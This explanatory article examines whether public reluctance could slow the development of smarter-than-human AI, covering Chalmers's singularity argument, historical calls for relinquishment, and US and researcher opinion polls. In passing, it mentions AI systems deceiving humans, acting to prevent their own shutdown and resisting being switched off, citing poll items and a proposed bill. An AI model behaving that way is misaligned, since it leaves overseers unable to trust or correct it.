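# Public reluctance to build smarter-than-human machines, and whether it can slow AI

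## What is the claim that reluctance could slow AI, and where did it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people do with their minds. Since at least the 1960s, some mathematicians and philosophers have expected such systems to pass the human level and then keep improving quickly, because a machine better than people at designing machines could design its own successor. Engineering problems may prevent this, or people may decide that they do not want machines more capable than themselves and either not build them or stop others from building them.

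In *The Singularity* (2010), the Australian philosopher David Chalmers supplied the terms for this second possibility and judged it more likely than the other potential obstacles. His term "disinclination", or reluctance in plainer language, means an unwillingness to create machines more capable than humans, whether or not any rule forbids it. "Active prevention" means using law, money or force to stop others from creating such machines. A reluctant person may not try to stop anyone else, and a government may prevent development for reasons of state while most of its citizens have no opinion. "Superintelligence" means an AI system that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, though the exact threshold varies among laws, polls and philosophers.

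### The argument in three steps

The starting point was an idea of the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, so such a machine would design better ones, those would design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. "Singularity" is the popular name for this event. Chalmers wanted the reasoning in a form that would oblige an opponent to say which step fails, and for that he needed three labels:

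- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which a chess program counts as AI.
- AI+ is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers also calls this superintelligence, so his bar is a good deal higher than the general definition above.

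The argument then has three premises:

1. People will create AI before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).

It follows that AI++ will arrive before too long, unless there are defeaters. The time limits are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at over one half.

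He gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should manage it faster. The extension premise depends on how the first AI is made. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot adjust the method to produce geniuses. Programmers, however, can nearly always find something to improve in a program or learning algorithm.

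The amplification premise needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every system can build a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, then after 49 generations the newest system is more than a hundred times as capable as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total improvement levels off at about 21 per cent and no explosion occurs. Chalmers thought this kind of diminishing return was perhaps the most serious technical objection to his argument, though he still found the proportionality thesis plausible.

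### Where reluctance comes in

What people want enters the argument through the words "absent defeaters", which qualify every step. Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that keeps people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. This includes a choice not to build AI, but not an inability to build it. If nobody could ever simulate a brain or find another route to AI, the equivalence premise would be false.

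A looser definition would have reduced the conclusion to "there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it", which is close to a truism. Some critics still read the phrase loosely. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) about a talk in which Chalmers presented the argument, glossed it as "absent anything that may get in the way", and complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines all three terms and rules out the loose reading.

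Defeaters are one of three kinds of obstacle in the paper. Chalmers sums up the singularity as a combination of self-amplification, correlation and manifestation, and each kind of obstacle is a failure of one of those three parts.

| Obstacle | What fails | Cases in Chalmers's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The ability to build better minds does not feed on itself | Humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence; humans fall just short of the point of takeoff; returns diminish |
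| Correlation | The ability that grows does not bring others with it | Programming skill explodes, while skill at science or at making peace does not |
| Manifestation: situational defeaters | Circumstances keep systems from using their ability | Global war; a nanotechnology accident; shortages of energy or money |
| Manifestation: motivational defeaters | Those who could build do not want to, or others who object stop them | Human disinclination; active prevention by legal, financial or military means; AI+ systems that do not want successors |

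The distinction between situational and motivational defeaters comes from a principle about action. Someone who is able to do something will do it if they want to enough and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. So when an able agent doesn't act, either they don't want to enough or the circumstances are unfavourable. Active prevention is slightly awkward to classify, because the law seems like a circumstance to a researcher whose laboratory the police have closed. Chalmers classifies it as motivational because of the motives of the people who do the preventing.

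Chalmers thinks that "most humans" might become unwilling to create AI or AI+ as the prospect gets nearer. He calls active prevention "entirely possible" but doubts that it could succeed indefinitely. In a footnote, he reports that an audience at the West Point military academy expected fear of foreign rivals to rule it out. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, but that it is "far from obvious" that there will be any defeaters at all. Motivational defeaters could therefore be the most likely kind and still be unlikely. People who cite Chalmers for the view that reluctance will probably stop superintelligence leave out this caution.

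The phrase "most humans" raises a harder problem. By Chalmers's own principle, the motives that matter are those of whoever is able to build an AI+ system, and most humans never will be. He considers a version of this problem for machines. A believer in the singularity might say that a single AI+ that greatly values creating still more intelligent systems is enough to overcome every motivational defeater. Chalmers concedes that this may well be right if such a system comes first, but if other AI+ systems already exist, they may be able to control it. The same reasoning applies to people. Disinclination alone is enough only if nearly everyone capable of building the machine shares it. Otherwise, the reluctant majority has to turn to active prevention, and its success depends more on its power than on its opinion.

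The argument does not establish how likely any of this is. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) summarised the defeaters as natural disasters or a lack of motivation, and argued that one of them was predictable. He suggested that if superintelligence is likely, it has probably arisen already, people are probably living in a simulation that it runs, and the simulation's makers will probably destroy them before they become a threat. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers found flaws in this reasoning but did not insist that catastrophe was improbable. He wrote that he was content with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity if no defeater occurs. How likely people are to refuse is a question about politics and psychology, and Chalmers had already said in the original paper that considerations internal to AI could not settle it.

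### From "defeater" to "speed bump"

The AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, went through the same list of obstacles and agreed with Chalmers about the ranking. Disinclination, he wrote, is "the most (but not very) likely defeater of a singularity". He then announced that he would assume no defeaters for the rest of the paper, and he kept his analysis for limits on intelligence itself. (Readers who compare the two should know that Hutter uses "super-intelligence" for AI+, where Chalmers uses it for AI++.)

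He also said that resisting technology or market forces is politically very difficult though not impossible, citing the slow progress of talks on climate change. He thought preventing research on general-purpose AI would be about as hard, and preventing faster computers harder still. He added that a singularity might already be unavoidable, just as a spaceship close to a black hole might be able to escape in principle but lack the engines to do it.

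In the same year, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. To assess when AI might arrive, they considered what would hasten it and what "speed bumps" would slow it. One of the speed bumps is disinclination, in which they include active prevention. They report that Chalmers and Hutter both thought this speed bump the most likely.

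The change of word is reasonable and, for practical purposes, probably an improvement. A defeater need not last forever. One of Chalmers's own examples is a nuclear war that sets technology back, and he doubted that prevention could hold indefinitely. A delay of some decades would fit his definition, and one can try to estimate it, unlike permanent refusal.

The summary leaves out other details, including Hutter's "but not very", without which a lukewarm remark becomes something like a prediction. It also omits the stage at which reluctance acts. For Chalmers, defeaters can arise on the way to AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++. If the public welcomed human-level machines and became afraid only after encountering them, its reluctance would still be a defeater, but it would not be a speed bump on the road to AI, because AI would already exist.

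Muehlhauser and Salamon also describe disinclination as something that humans feel, while Chalmers thought machines might be disinclined too. He considered it "certainly possible" that AI+ systems would not want to create successors, either because their designers had made them unwilling or because they were intelligent enough to see that a more capable successor was against their own interests. They might also be able to stop others from going further. His later reply to commentators is just as broad, describing motivational defeaters as disinterest or a decision not to create successor systems, without specifying who decides. His decision to rank motivational defeaters first therefore depends, to an unknown degree, on the motives of machines that do not yet exist, which a poll of people cannot test.

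These texts contain very little evidence about human reluctance. Chalmers offers a few sentences and the conversation at West Point, and Hutter offers an analogy with climate policy. Neither cites a survey or examines a case where people gave up a technology. They had good reason to take the possibility seriously but no basis for estimating how large it was.

### Earlier calls to refuse

The idea of refusing to build such machines is about a century and a half older than the terms now used to discuss it. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. People, he wrote, "are ourselves creating our own successors", and would in time be to machines what dogs and horses are to people. The letter is partly a joke, and Butler allows that humans might live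 better as the pets of kindly machines than they do now. It ends by demanding a war to the death in which people destroy every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he adds, then the damage is already done and "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

That last point raises a difficulty for any policy of refusal. People object to machines most strongly when the machines are most important, and by then people may depend on them too heavily to give them up. Butler also foresaw how this dependence would arise. He expected people to help machines reproduce because "man's interest lies in that direction".

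In his novel *Erewhon*, published anonymously in 1872, Butler imagined a society that had turned against its machines. He says in the preface that the 1863 letter was the first part of the novel to be written. According to the website History of Information, the Erewhonians believed that machines were potentially dangerous, and a revolution had destroyed most of their mechanical inventions. They feared what machines might become and acted before it happened. The case against the machines appears in a chapter called *The Book of the Machines*, which opens by describing the young earth as a hot ball with a cooling crust. An observer who knew no science would have sworn that nothing conscious could ever come out of it.

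The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a different form of reluctance in his list of objections to the idea that machines can think. The objection he called "Heads in the Sand" holds that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He thought that people seldom said this openly but that it affected most of those who considered the matter, probably intellectuals most of all, since they value the power of thinking more highly than others do. He did not think the objection was worth refuting and wrote that "consolation would be more appropriate."

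The objection is a weak argument about what machines can do, but it is more useful as an observation about people. Unease makes the people Turing describes disbelieve in the machines, so they have no reason to oppose anyone who is building them. This is rather discouraging for those who expect fear to produce restraint.

Half a century later Bill Joy (2000), a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed refusal as a policy. Writing in the magazine Wired about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, he concluded that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had precedents in the United States, which had given up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions, and in the treaties that had put such renunciations into law for biological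 weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

Joy acknowledged the weak points. He thought the worst risk was an arms race, which is very hard to end once it has begun. Much would also depend on verification, or checking that others keep to the limits they have accepted. He said this gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear weapons had been comparatively easy to verify, because inspectors could measure radioactivity and governments could keep the military research in national laboratories. Robotics and the other new fields had large commercial markets and no clear line between civil and military use. Verification there would require unprecedented access to companies' private information, as well as scientists willing to report their own employers.

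The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy within months, in *Promise and Peril*. He shared many of Joy's fears and said that he had helped to cause them, but he objected to the breadth of Joy's remedy. He argued that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". It would also fail, because nanotechnology comes from many separate efforts to make things smaller, so there is no single project to cancel. A ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. Kurzweil did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not develop devices able to copy themselves in the natural environment.

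By the end the two men disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Kurzweil said the dispute was over "the granularity of relinquishment", meaning how broad a category of technology people can and should give up. That question is difficult for machines smarter than humans. A rule against one dangerous design is acceptable because it gives up little and leaves most research alone. But if Chalmers's extension premise is right, continuing ordinary improvements leads to greater-than-human intelligence, so there is no obvious feature of the machine for a narrow rule to prohibit. The rule would have to limit capability itself, which is much closer to the broad relinquishment that Kurzweil rejected.

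Both of them were arguing about what people should do. In *The Artilect War* (2008), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis instead predicted what people would do. He expected world politics later in the twenty-first century to be dominated by whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects. "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would oppose it, and "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. The conflict would end in a war that killed billions. He already held this view three years before Joy's essay, when Hal Finney (1997) discussed it in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* after an interview de Garis gave to Wired.

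De Garis took mass opposition more seriously than anyone else in this history, but he did not expect it to work. His essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* calls the rise of the artilect probably inevitable, given the economic and military pressure to build it. Some of his numbers are hard to believe. He predicted that within ten to twenty years, annual spending on brain-based computing would reach hundreds of trillions of dollars, which is more than the output of the whole world economy. His forecast of war is no better supported. Still, he raised a possibility that the others passed over, that reluctance might grow very strong and cause conflict without slowing AI. His own case is also a small piece of evidence about reluctance, since he was directing a project to build artificial brains even though he wrote that the prospect kept him awake at night.

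### Four links from unease to delay

Reluctance can slow AI only if four things happen in sequence. First, growing AI capability makes people uneasy. Second, the unease becomes salient, meaning that it affects how people vote or act, not just what they say when asked. Third, this salience leads to a constraint. The constraint might be a pause, which is a temporary halt until a stated condition is met; a ban, which has no end date; a capability limit, which is a ceiling that regulators can raise as safeguards improve; or a refusal by people whose land, money or labour the developers need. Fourth, the constraint slows development.

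Each link can fail. Growing capability may please people for a long time before it frightens them. De Garis expected this, with early machines cleaning the house and teaching the children. Unease may turn into the disbelief that Turing described, or people may find no way to express it. Joy complained that the dangers were almost upon the world and that people seemed "hardly to have noticed". An issue can hold public attention for decades and still produce weak rules, as Hutter's example of climate change suggests. Even strict rules may change little if the work moves to another country or, as Kurzweil feared, goes underground.

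Because all four links have to hold, moderate confidence in each one gives low confidence in the whole chain. If, for illustration, each link has a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 24 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 66 per cent. The chance also depends on how much delay is required, because a constraint that delays developers by six months is far easier to get than one that delays them by twenty years.

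Reluctance can slow AI without voters or laws if the reluctant people are the engineers and executives who would otherwise build the machines. This kind of disinclination is the closest to Chalmers's principle about action, because it concerns the motives of the people who have the ability to build them. It can slow the work only as long as nobody equally able is willing to take their place.

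## Do people object to machines smarter than humans?

Since Chalmers raised the possibility of mass disinclination, pollsters have run dozens of surveys on AI, most of them in the United States. Clear majorities of Americans want AI to develop more slowly. It is harder to establish how many object to smarter-than-human machines as such, because few pollsters have asked, and the result depends heavily on the answer options they offer.

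Four attitudes go under the name of public opposition to AI:

- AI is developing too fast.
- Developers should slow down.
- Developers should pause, for instance until they prove their systems safe.
- Nobody should ever build superintelligence.

Only the last is plainly disinclination in Chalmers's sense, and people can hold any of the other attitudes without it. A teacher who thinks AI is moving too fast for her school to adapt may only want the school to be better prepared. News reports often treat these attitudes as the same. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, wrote that 70 per cent of Americans under 30 "think the technology should be slowed", but the pollsters had asked whether AI was developing too fast.

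### The pace of AI

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, ran that poll between 24 and 28 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent thought the pace "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow".

Other pollsters get much the same result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 per cent in February 2026. Another 16 per cent were not sure, which left smaller shares for "about the right pace" (19 per cent) and "too slowly" (2 per cent). YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent for "too fast" in a poll of 9 to 11 May. None of these organisations campaigns on AI, so the figure of roughly two-thirds is about as reliable as any in this field.

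A Fox News poll asked registered voters about the *use* of AI in the United States, and 6 in 10 said it was moving too quickly. People seem to give almost the same answer about the spread of AI through offices and phones as about the development of more capable systems. Many may not separate the two, so it is less certain what such polls measure.

### Slowing down and pausing

Most Americans also favour a slowdown when asked directly. In August 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox reported that 72 per cent wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up.

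People can agree with a slowdown without having thought much about it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites an Ipsos survey from March 2026 in which 66 per cent agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76 per cent agreed that people need to keep up with the advance of AI. At least 42 per cent must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible even though the first is about resisting the advance and the second is about accepting it.

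CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September 2026. Respondents wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought that the United States needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China does. The United States can slow down and stay ahead only if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough to survive a slowdown. A politician could cite the poll as public support for either slowing AI down or racing China.

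Support for a pause in AI development depends on how the pollster describes it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published an open letter asking developers to pause their largest experiments for six months. YouGov tested public support for the idea in three wordings. One included a short statement of the case against a pause, and found 60 per cent support and 21 per cent opposition. In April the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 adults using what it considered a more neutral wording, which also mentioned the opposing view of "other technology leaders". It estimated that 51 per cent of adults would support such a pause and 25 per cent would oppose it.

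### Superintelligence itself

FLI returned to the subject in 2025 with a poll of its own. In Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the headline result is that 64 per cent of adults think nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or think nobody should ever develop it. By coincidence, 64 per cent also supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. (Neither figure has anything to do with the AP-NORC result, which happens to be 64 per cent as well.)

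The pollster's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes a survey of 2,000 adults conducted by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm showed them descriptions of two kinds of system. "Expert-level AI" performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and pursues complex goals on its own. "Superhuman AI" systems "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to what superintelligence generally means.

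| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | about 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 34 per cent is what remains of the 64 after subtracting the 30 who chose "never".

The first row is probably the most direct evidence that some people object to machines *because* they would be smarter than humans. Outright refusal nearly doubles when the machine surpasses everybody instead of matching experts. But the descriptions also differed in tone. Respondents read that critics of expert-level AI "warn of significant risks", while critics of superhuman AI "warn of extreme risks". The text on superhuman AI also promised larger benefits, and it is unclear how the two changes balance. Respondents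 also rated lists of benefits and risks, including human extinction. If they did so before giving their overall position, which is the order in the pollster's report, they had just considered the worst case.

Two other polls seem to show that far more than 30 per cent favour prohibition. In September 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans, again for the AI Policy Institute, and Vox reported that 63 per cent of voters thought regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. Three years later the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams reported that 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it.

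The answer options people were given explain most of the contradiction. In the FLI poll, more than half of those who oppose superhuman AI would accept it if it were proven safe. When a poll offers only support for a ban or opposition to it, most of these people presumably choose the ban, since they oppose development on present terms. A majority can therefore support a ban in a survey even though only three in ten want it to be permanent. If a government announced convincing proof of safety, that majority might disappear.

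Another problem with the Data for Progress result is that the bill does two things. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Someone who likes the pause but has doubts about the ban has to give one answer to both. Common Dreams also describes the systems the bill would forbid as able to surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. If the pollsters used similar terms, they were asking people whether to ban machines that are uncontrollable by definition, and the reasons for the 25 per cent's answer are unclear.

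GovAI (2019), a research centre then at the University of Oxford, asked Americans whether they supported developing high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. This is well short of superintelligence. GovAI described support as mixed, and AI Impacts lists the figures as 31 per cent in support and 27 per cent opposed. The survey predates ChatGPT by several years, so it is a poor guide to opinion now, but it does show that polls don't always find a majority against very capable machines.

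### China, wording and sponsors

In repeated polls, most Americans have chosen caution even when presented with the usual argument against slowing down, which is that China would then overtake the United States. In a December 2025 *Fox News Poll* (Balara 2025), 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The AI Policy Institute tested five versions of the argument in September 2023, and Vox reported that a majority rejected each one. In response to one version, 67 per cent wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become even at the risk of American companies falling behind China, and 14 per cent disagreed.

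The 2 in 10 who chose speed in the Fox poll outnumber the 2 to 8 per cent who say that AI is moving too slowly. A choice between only two options seems to produce about a fifth for speed, whether or not it mentions a foreign rival. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes a similar choice in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, with no reference to China. In that poll, 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23 per cent favoured rapid advance. The wording also favours caution, since hardly anyone would object to getting AI right.

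The CBS poll suggests that people are nonetheless concerned about China. Those who choose safety over speed in one question may still agree in another that the United States must develop AI faster than China, without having to say which goal they would give up.

Leaving out a middle answer can change poll results even more than mentioning a rival country does. In October 2026 ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI is good or bad for society, and 57 per cent said bad while 42 per cent said good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a June and July survey that asked 1,320 adults about AI's effects on the country over ten years and let them answer that these would be equally positive and negative. In that survey, 39 per cent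 expected a negative impact, 18 per cent a positive one and 35 per cent an equal mixture. The questions are not identical, but many of AI's apparent supporters seem to be ambivalent people who had to pick a side. Pew Research Center (2026) also allows a middle answer. In June, 52 per cent of its 3,488 respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally.

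Sponsors also matter because they choose the questions. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* describes the institute's purpose as educating policymakers and the public about the need for oversight to reduce "the catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence". FLI has an equally clear position, and Data for Progress asked about a bill from the political left. The three polls here that came closest to asking whether to forbid superintelligence all came from organisations with a stake in the answer. This doesn't make the polls wrong. YouGov did the fieldwork for the AI Policy Institute, FLI published its pollster's full report, and FLI calls for more studies by independent researchers. But nobody has yet checked the 30 per cent for "never" in the way that Pew and Fox News have in effect checked AP-NORC's 64 per cent.

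Advocacy groups' polls do not always produce higher figures than other polls. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans, Ted Cruz and Big Tech Want to* reports that 57 per cent of voters want more government oversight of AI companies even if progress is slower. Axios Harris found a much higher figure with a question that made haste sound foolish.

The FLI poll suggests that people hold some of these views loosely. It asked about several approaches to developing AI separately, so respondents could support more than one. Among people who work in AI and machine learning, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development. Heavily regulated development had the most support in this group, so some of them must have supported both.

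### What people have in mind

Most of the worry about AI has nothing to do with superintelligence. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, 77 per cent worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos and 71 per cent worried about permanent job losses. Two-thirds feared that people would give up human relationships for AI companions, and 61 per cent were concerned about the electricity AI needs (Newsmax, *Reuters/Ipsos Poll*, 2025). *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults from March 2026, in which 70 per cent expected fewer job opportunities and nearly two-thirds expected worse education.

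Many surveys don't give people a chance to mention larger concerns. The Annenberg researchers asked about AI's impact in 13 areas, from household utility costs to the creative arts, but loss of control over AI was not one of them. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69 per cent expected harm, and most optimistic about medical research, where 57 per cent expected benefit.

When pollsters do ask about this, the answers vary widely with the question. The 61% in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) includes anyone who believed that AI "could" threaten civilisation. Fox News asked 1,004 registered voters in early March 2026 how concerned they were that AI will eventually take control of humans. ABC and its partners asked about the level of risk.

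| What respondents said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control | AP-NORC, September 2026 | about 80% |
| Potential human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | FLI, September–October 2025 | 66% |
| AI could threaten civilisation | Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 61% |
| They are extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans | Fox News, March 2026 | 52% |
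| The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 33% |

The items at the top of the table are easy to agree with, because agreeing requires no sacrifice and "human control" might mean anything from an off switch to a manager who checks the chatbot's work. The last question is the most demanding, and the same respondents were about twice as likely to see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73 per cent) or eliminating many jobs (65 per cent).

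That 33 per cent is close to the 30 per cent in the FLI poll who would never develop superhuman AI, and to the 37 per cent in a March 2025 YouGov survey, cited by FLI, who were concerned that AI could end the human race. The samples and questions differ, and no one knows how far the three groups overlap. A reasonable guess is that about a third of Americans object to superintelligence itself, and not just to AI's effects on their jobs and bills. The rest of the usual majority, roughly another third of Americans, wants caution and would probably accept quite powerful machines from someone it trusted.

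People may not treat job losses and extinction as separate worries. CBS News found that those who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other respects. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, said his main concern was job losses, including his own, and then brought up *The Terminator*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters who are made to choose lean towards economic disruption as a bigger worry than AI escaping human control, though they may still fear the latter a good deal.

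A large part of the American public opposes smarter-than-human machines but expects somebody to build them. Few Americans now show the disbelief that Turing described. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median adult expects superintelligence within five years. In the FLI poll, 67 per cent expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, and only 23 per cent thought that technical limits or the government would prevent it.

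Knowledge of AI seems to increase opposition, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they could identify what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. But some items covered AI's ability to deceive humans and to act to prevent its own shutdown, so people who had heard alarming news about AI scored higher, and this accounts for part of the correlation. Respondents who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more favourable to development than average.

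Respondents in the ABC poll also rated AI worse for society than for themselves. While 57 per cent called it bad for society, 49 per cent called it bad for them personally and 50 per cent called it good for them. At least 8 per cent of the sample must therefore think that AI harms society without harming them. People may well use a chatbot every day and still tell a pollster that its makers should stop.

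### Party and age

Democrats are warier of AI than Republicans on most questions. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov found a much smaller gap in late May, 71 to 66 per cent, with independents lowest at 59. Support for the Sanders–Casar bill ranged from 72 per cent among Democrats to 63 per cent among Republicans, a narrow range for a bill from two of the most left-wing members of Congress.

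The pattern is less regular for fears of machines taking over. An April 2026 poll by Fox News (2026) found that 53 per cent of Republicans viewed AI favourably, while 61 per cent of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. Yet in Fox's March poll, Republicans (58 per cent) and very conservative voters (63 per cent) were among the groups most concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. In the October ABC poll, by contrast, 40 per cent of Democrats feared extinction, compared with 24 per cent of Republicans. "Taking control" may trouble conservatives more than "extinction" does. President Trump had also called warnings about AI a "hoax" by October, and some of his supporters may have adopted his view.

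The pattern by age is less clear. Young adults are the most negative about AI's effects on the country. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of those under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a similar gap in a survey by Bentley University and Gallup. But polls disagree about which age group is more likely to think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC found it was the young, by 70 per cent to 60, while Fox News found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely to say so than those under 30. In YouGov's poll, 28 per cent of adults under 45 were content with the pace, compared with 18 per cent of older adults.

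Older people are more opposed to superhuman AI than younger people. In the FLI poll, 45 per cent of opponents were 55 or older, while 39 per cent of supporters were between 18 and 34. About two-thirds of supporters were men. The age difference may arise because young people worry more about their careers, while older people, who have less at stake in the job market, react more to the idea of a machine that outthinks everyone. In the Annenberg survey, 69 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm employment, against 50 per cent of those 65 and over. This explanation is tentative because the subgroups are small (Annenberg had 213 respondents under 30) and the FLI poll is a year older than most of the others.

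### Other countries

Outside the United States, pollsters have mostly asked about the AI that people already use. Ipsos asked people in 26 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. *Ipsos longitudinal data (2026)*, a summary of figures from Stanford University's AI Index, puts the average share who agreed at 52 per cent in 2022 and 55 per cent in 2024. In 2024, national shares ranged from 36 per cent in the Netherlands to 83 per cent in China.

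The Chinese figure may be a fair sign of how welcome AI is in daily life there, but it does not measure whether people object to building smarter-than-human machines. It therefore doesn't show that only Westerners are reluctant, as people often claim. Half of Americans in the ABC poll called AI good for them personally, yet most Americans want it to slow down. Someone in Shanghai could likewise enjoy a translation app and oppose building a superintelligence.

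Newer international surveys have not filled the gap. In the Ipsos (2026) AI Monitor, 66 per cent of respondents expect AI products and services to profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years, and 49 per cent think AI's potential benefits for society outweigh its environmental costs. Ipsos (2026) also interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries in September and October 2025 for *Our Life With AI*, a survey sponsored by Google.

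There are no Chinese data comparable to the American results on a pause or on superintelligence, and none on whether Chinese respondents would accept a slower pace if the United States accepted one too. Without answers to those questions from a large representative sample in China, nobody can say whether the two publics disagree about smarter-than-human machines or only about the AI products now on sale.

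## Do the people who build AI share that reluctance?

In December 2024, about a third of surveyed AI researchers wanted progress to slow down, about a third wanted it to speed up, and most of the rest were content with the existing pace. The figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports the main 2024 results. AI Impacts did not publish those results until September 2026, and they don't reflect anything that happened after the survey.

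AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. It told them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally", which removes the usual reason for going fast, that a rival would get ahead. Even so, nearly two-thirds did not choose a slower pace.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | about 20,000 | 19,874 |
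| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Responses | 2,778 | 2,052 (AI Impacts analysed 1,580) |
| Prefer slower progress | 35% | 34% |
| of which "much slower" | 5% | 9% |
| Prefer the current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Prefer faster progress | 38% | 34% |
| Chance of extinction or similar, median | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction or similar, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |

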